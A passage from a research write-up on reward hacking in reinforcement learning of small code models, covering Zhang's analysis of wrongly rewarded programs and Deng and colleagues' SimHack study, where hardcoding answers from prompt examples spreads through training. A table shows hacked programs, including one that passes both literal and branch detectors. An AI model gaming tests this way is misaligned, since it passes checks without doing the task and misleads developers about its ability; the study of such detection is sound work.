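In the runs with the original tests, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The rest include cases where a flaw in a test suite caused the failure. The percentage covers only rewarded programs that failed the larger set, and it counts wrong programs whether or not they were hardcoded. The figures for two other small models were 45.37% and 62.78%.

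Most of the evidence suggests that training rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests:

- The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set was at its long-run level from the start. Over 400 steps it stayed flat in two models and fell in the third, and a run of twice the length showed no growth either.
- Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs.
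- The largest group of errors contained 55 different wrong programs, and none showed signs of hacking.

Zhang labels this part of the analysis exploratory and limits it to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Literal and branch checks would be of little use in such a run. Nearly every flag would be false because there would be almost no hardcoded programs to find, and a penalty would leave most of the wrongly rewarded code untouched. Better tests address the problem directly. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count was a good predictor of which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Training with the larger test set removed an 8.37-point inflation of the reward but did little for ability, as those runs finished only 0.20 points ahead on held-out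 tasks.

Hardcoding can take over under other conditions. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 950 LeetCode problems with example tests in the prompt. A program earned full reward if it passed either the complete tests or just the examples. The prompt also asked for the "most minimalist" code, which may favor a table for the same reason a length penalty can. At first, most programs that passed only the examples were mistaken attempts and clear hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated training.

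These findings are compatible. A mistake on one MBPP task may have little to do with the next task, whereas copying answers from the prompt works wherever the prompt contains them. Rewarding it on one problem can therefore make it more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimated this effect with SimHack, a simulator that learns from recorded training runs how success on one prompt changes behavior on the rest. They ranked prompts by how strongly hacking on each one spread, and published a program from each of the top three:

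| Task | What the program does | Literal check | Branch check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the ways to color a grid | Returns stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others | Matches 580986, a rare value | Finds all three tested sizes |
| Find the fewest copy-and-paste steps that make n letters | Returns 0 if n is 1, and otherwise n | Matches only 0 | Finds `n == 1`, which could also be a legitimate base case |
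| Build the alphabetically last string from a loop of strings | Reverses each string and joins them in reverse order | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

Either check would easily catch the first program. The second is closer to a heuristic solution, since its answer is right whenever n is prime. The third contains no stored answers or branches keyed to specific inputs, so a detector would have to test it on new inputs or compare it with what the task requires to find the fault. A developer who penalized only literal and branch matches would still reward the third program, which came from one of the prompts where hacking spread most.

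Deng and colleagues instead label hacks with held-out tests. In these runs, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every held-out test. This excludes most genuine solutions with a bug, but also any hardcoded program that happens to pass even one held-out test.

The labels in SimHack are an example of flags that a developer reports without changing the reward, but they can still improve later training. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orders for the training prompts in a second set of problems, with the same `run_tests()` loophole as Wong and colleagues' benchmark. With these orders, hacking took 96.6% longer on average to reach half of all programs than with four ordinary orders, and no program lost reward because of a flag.
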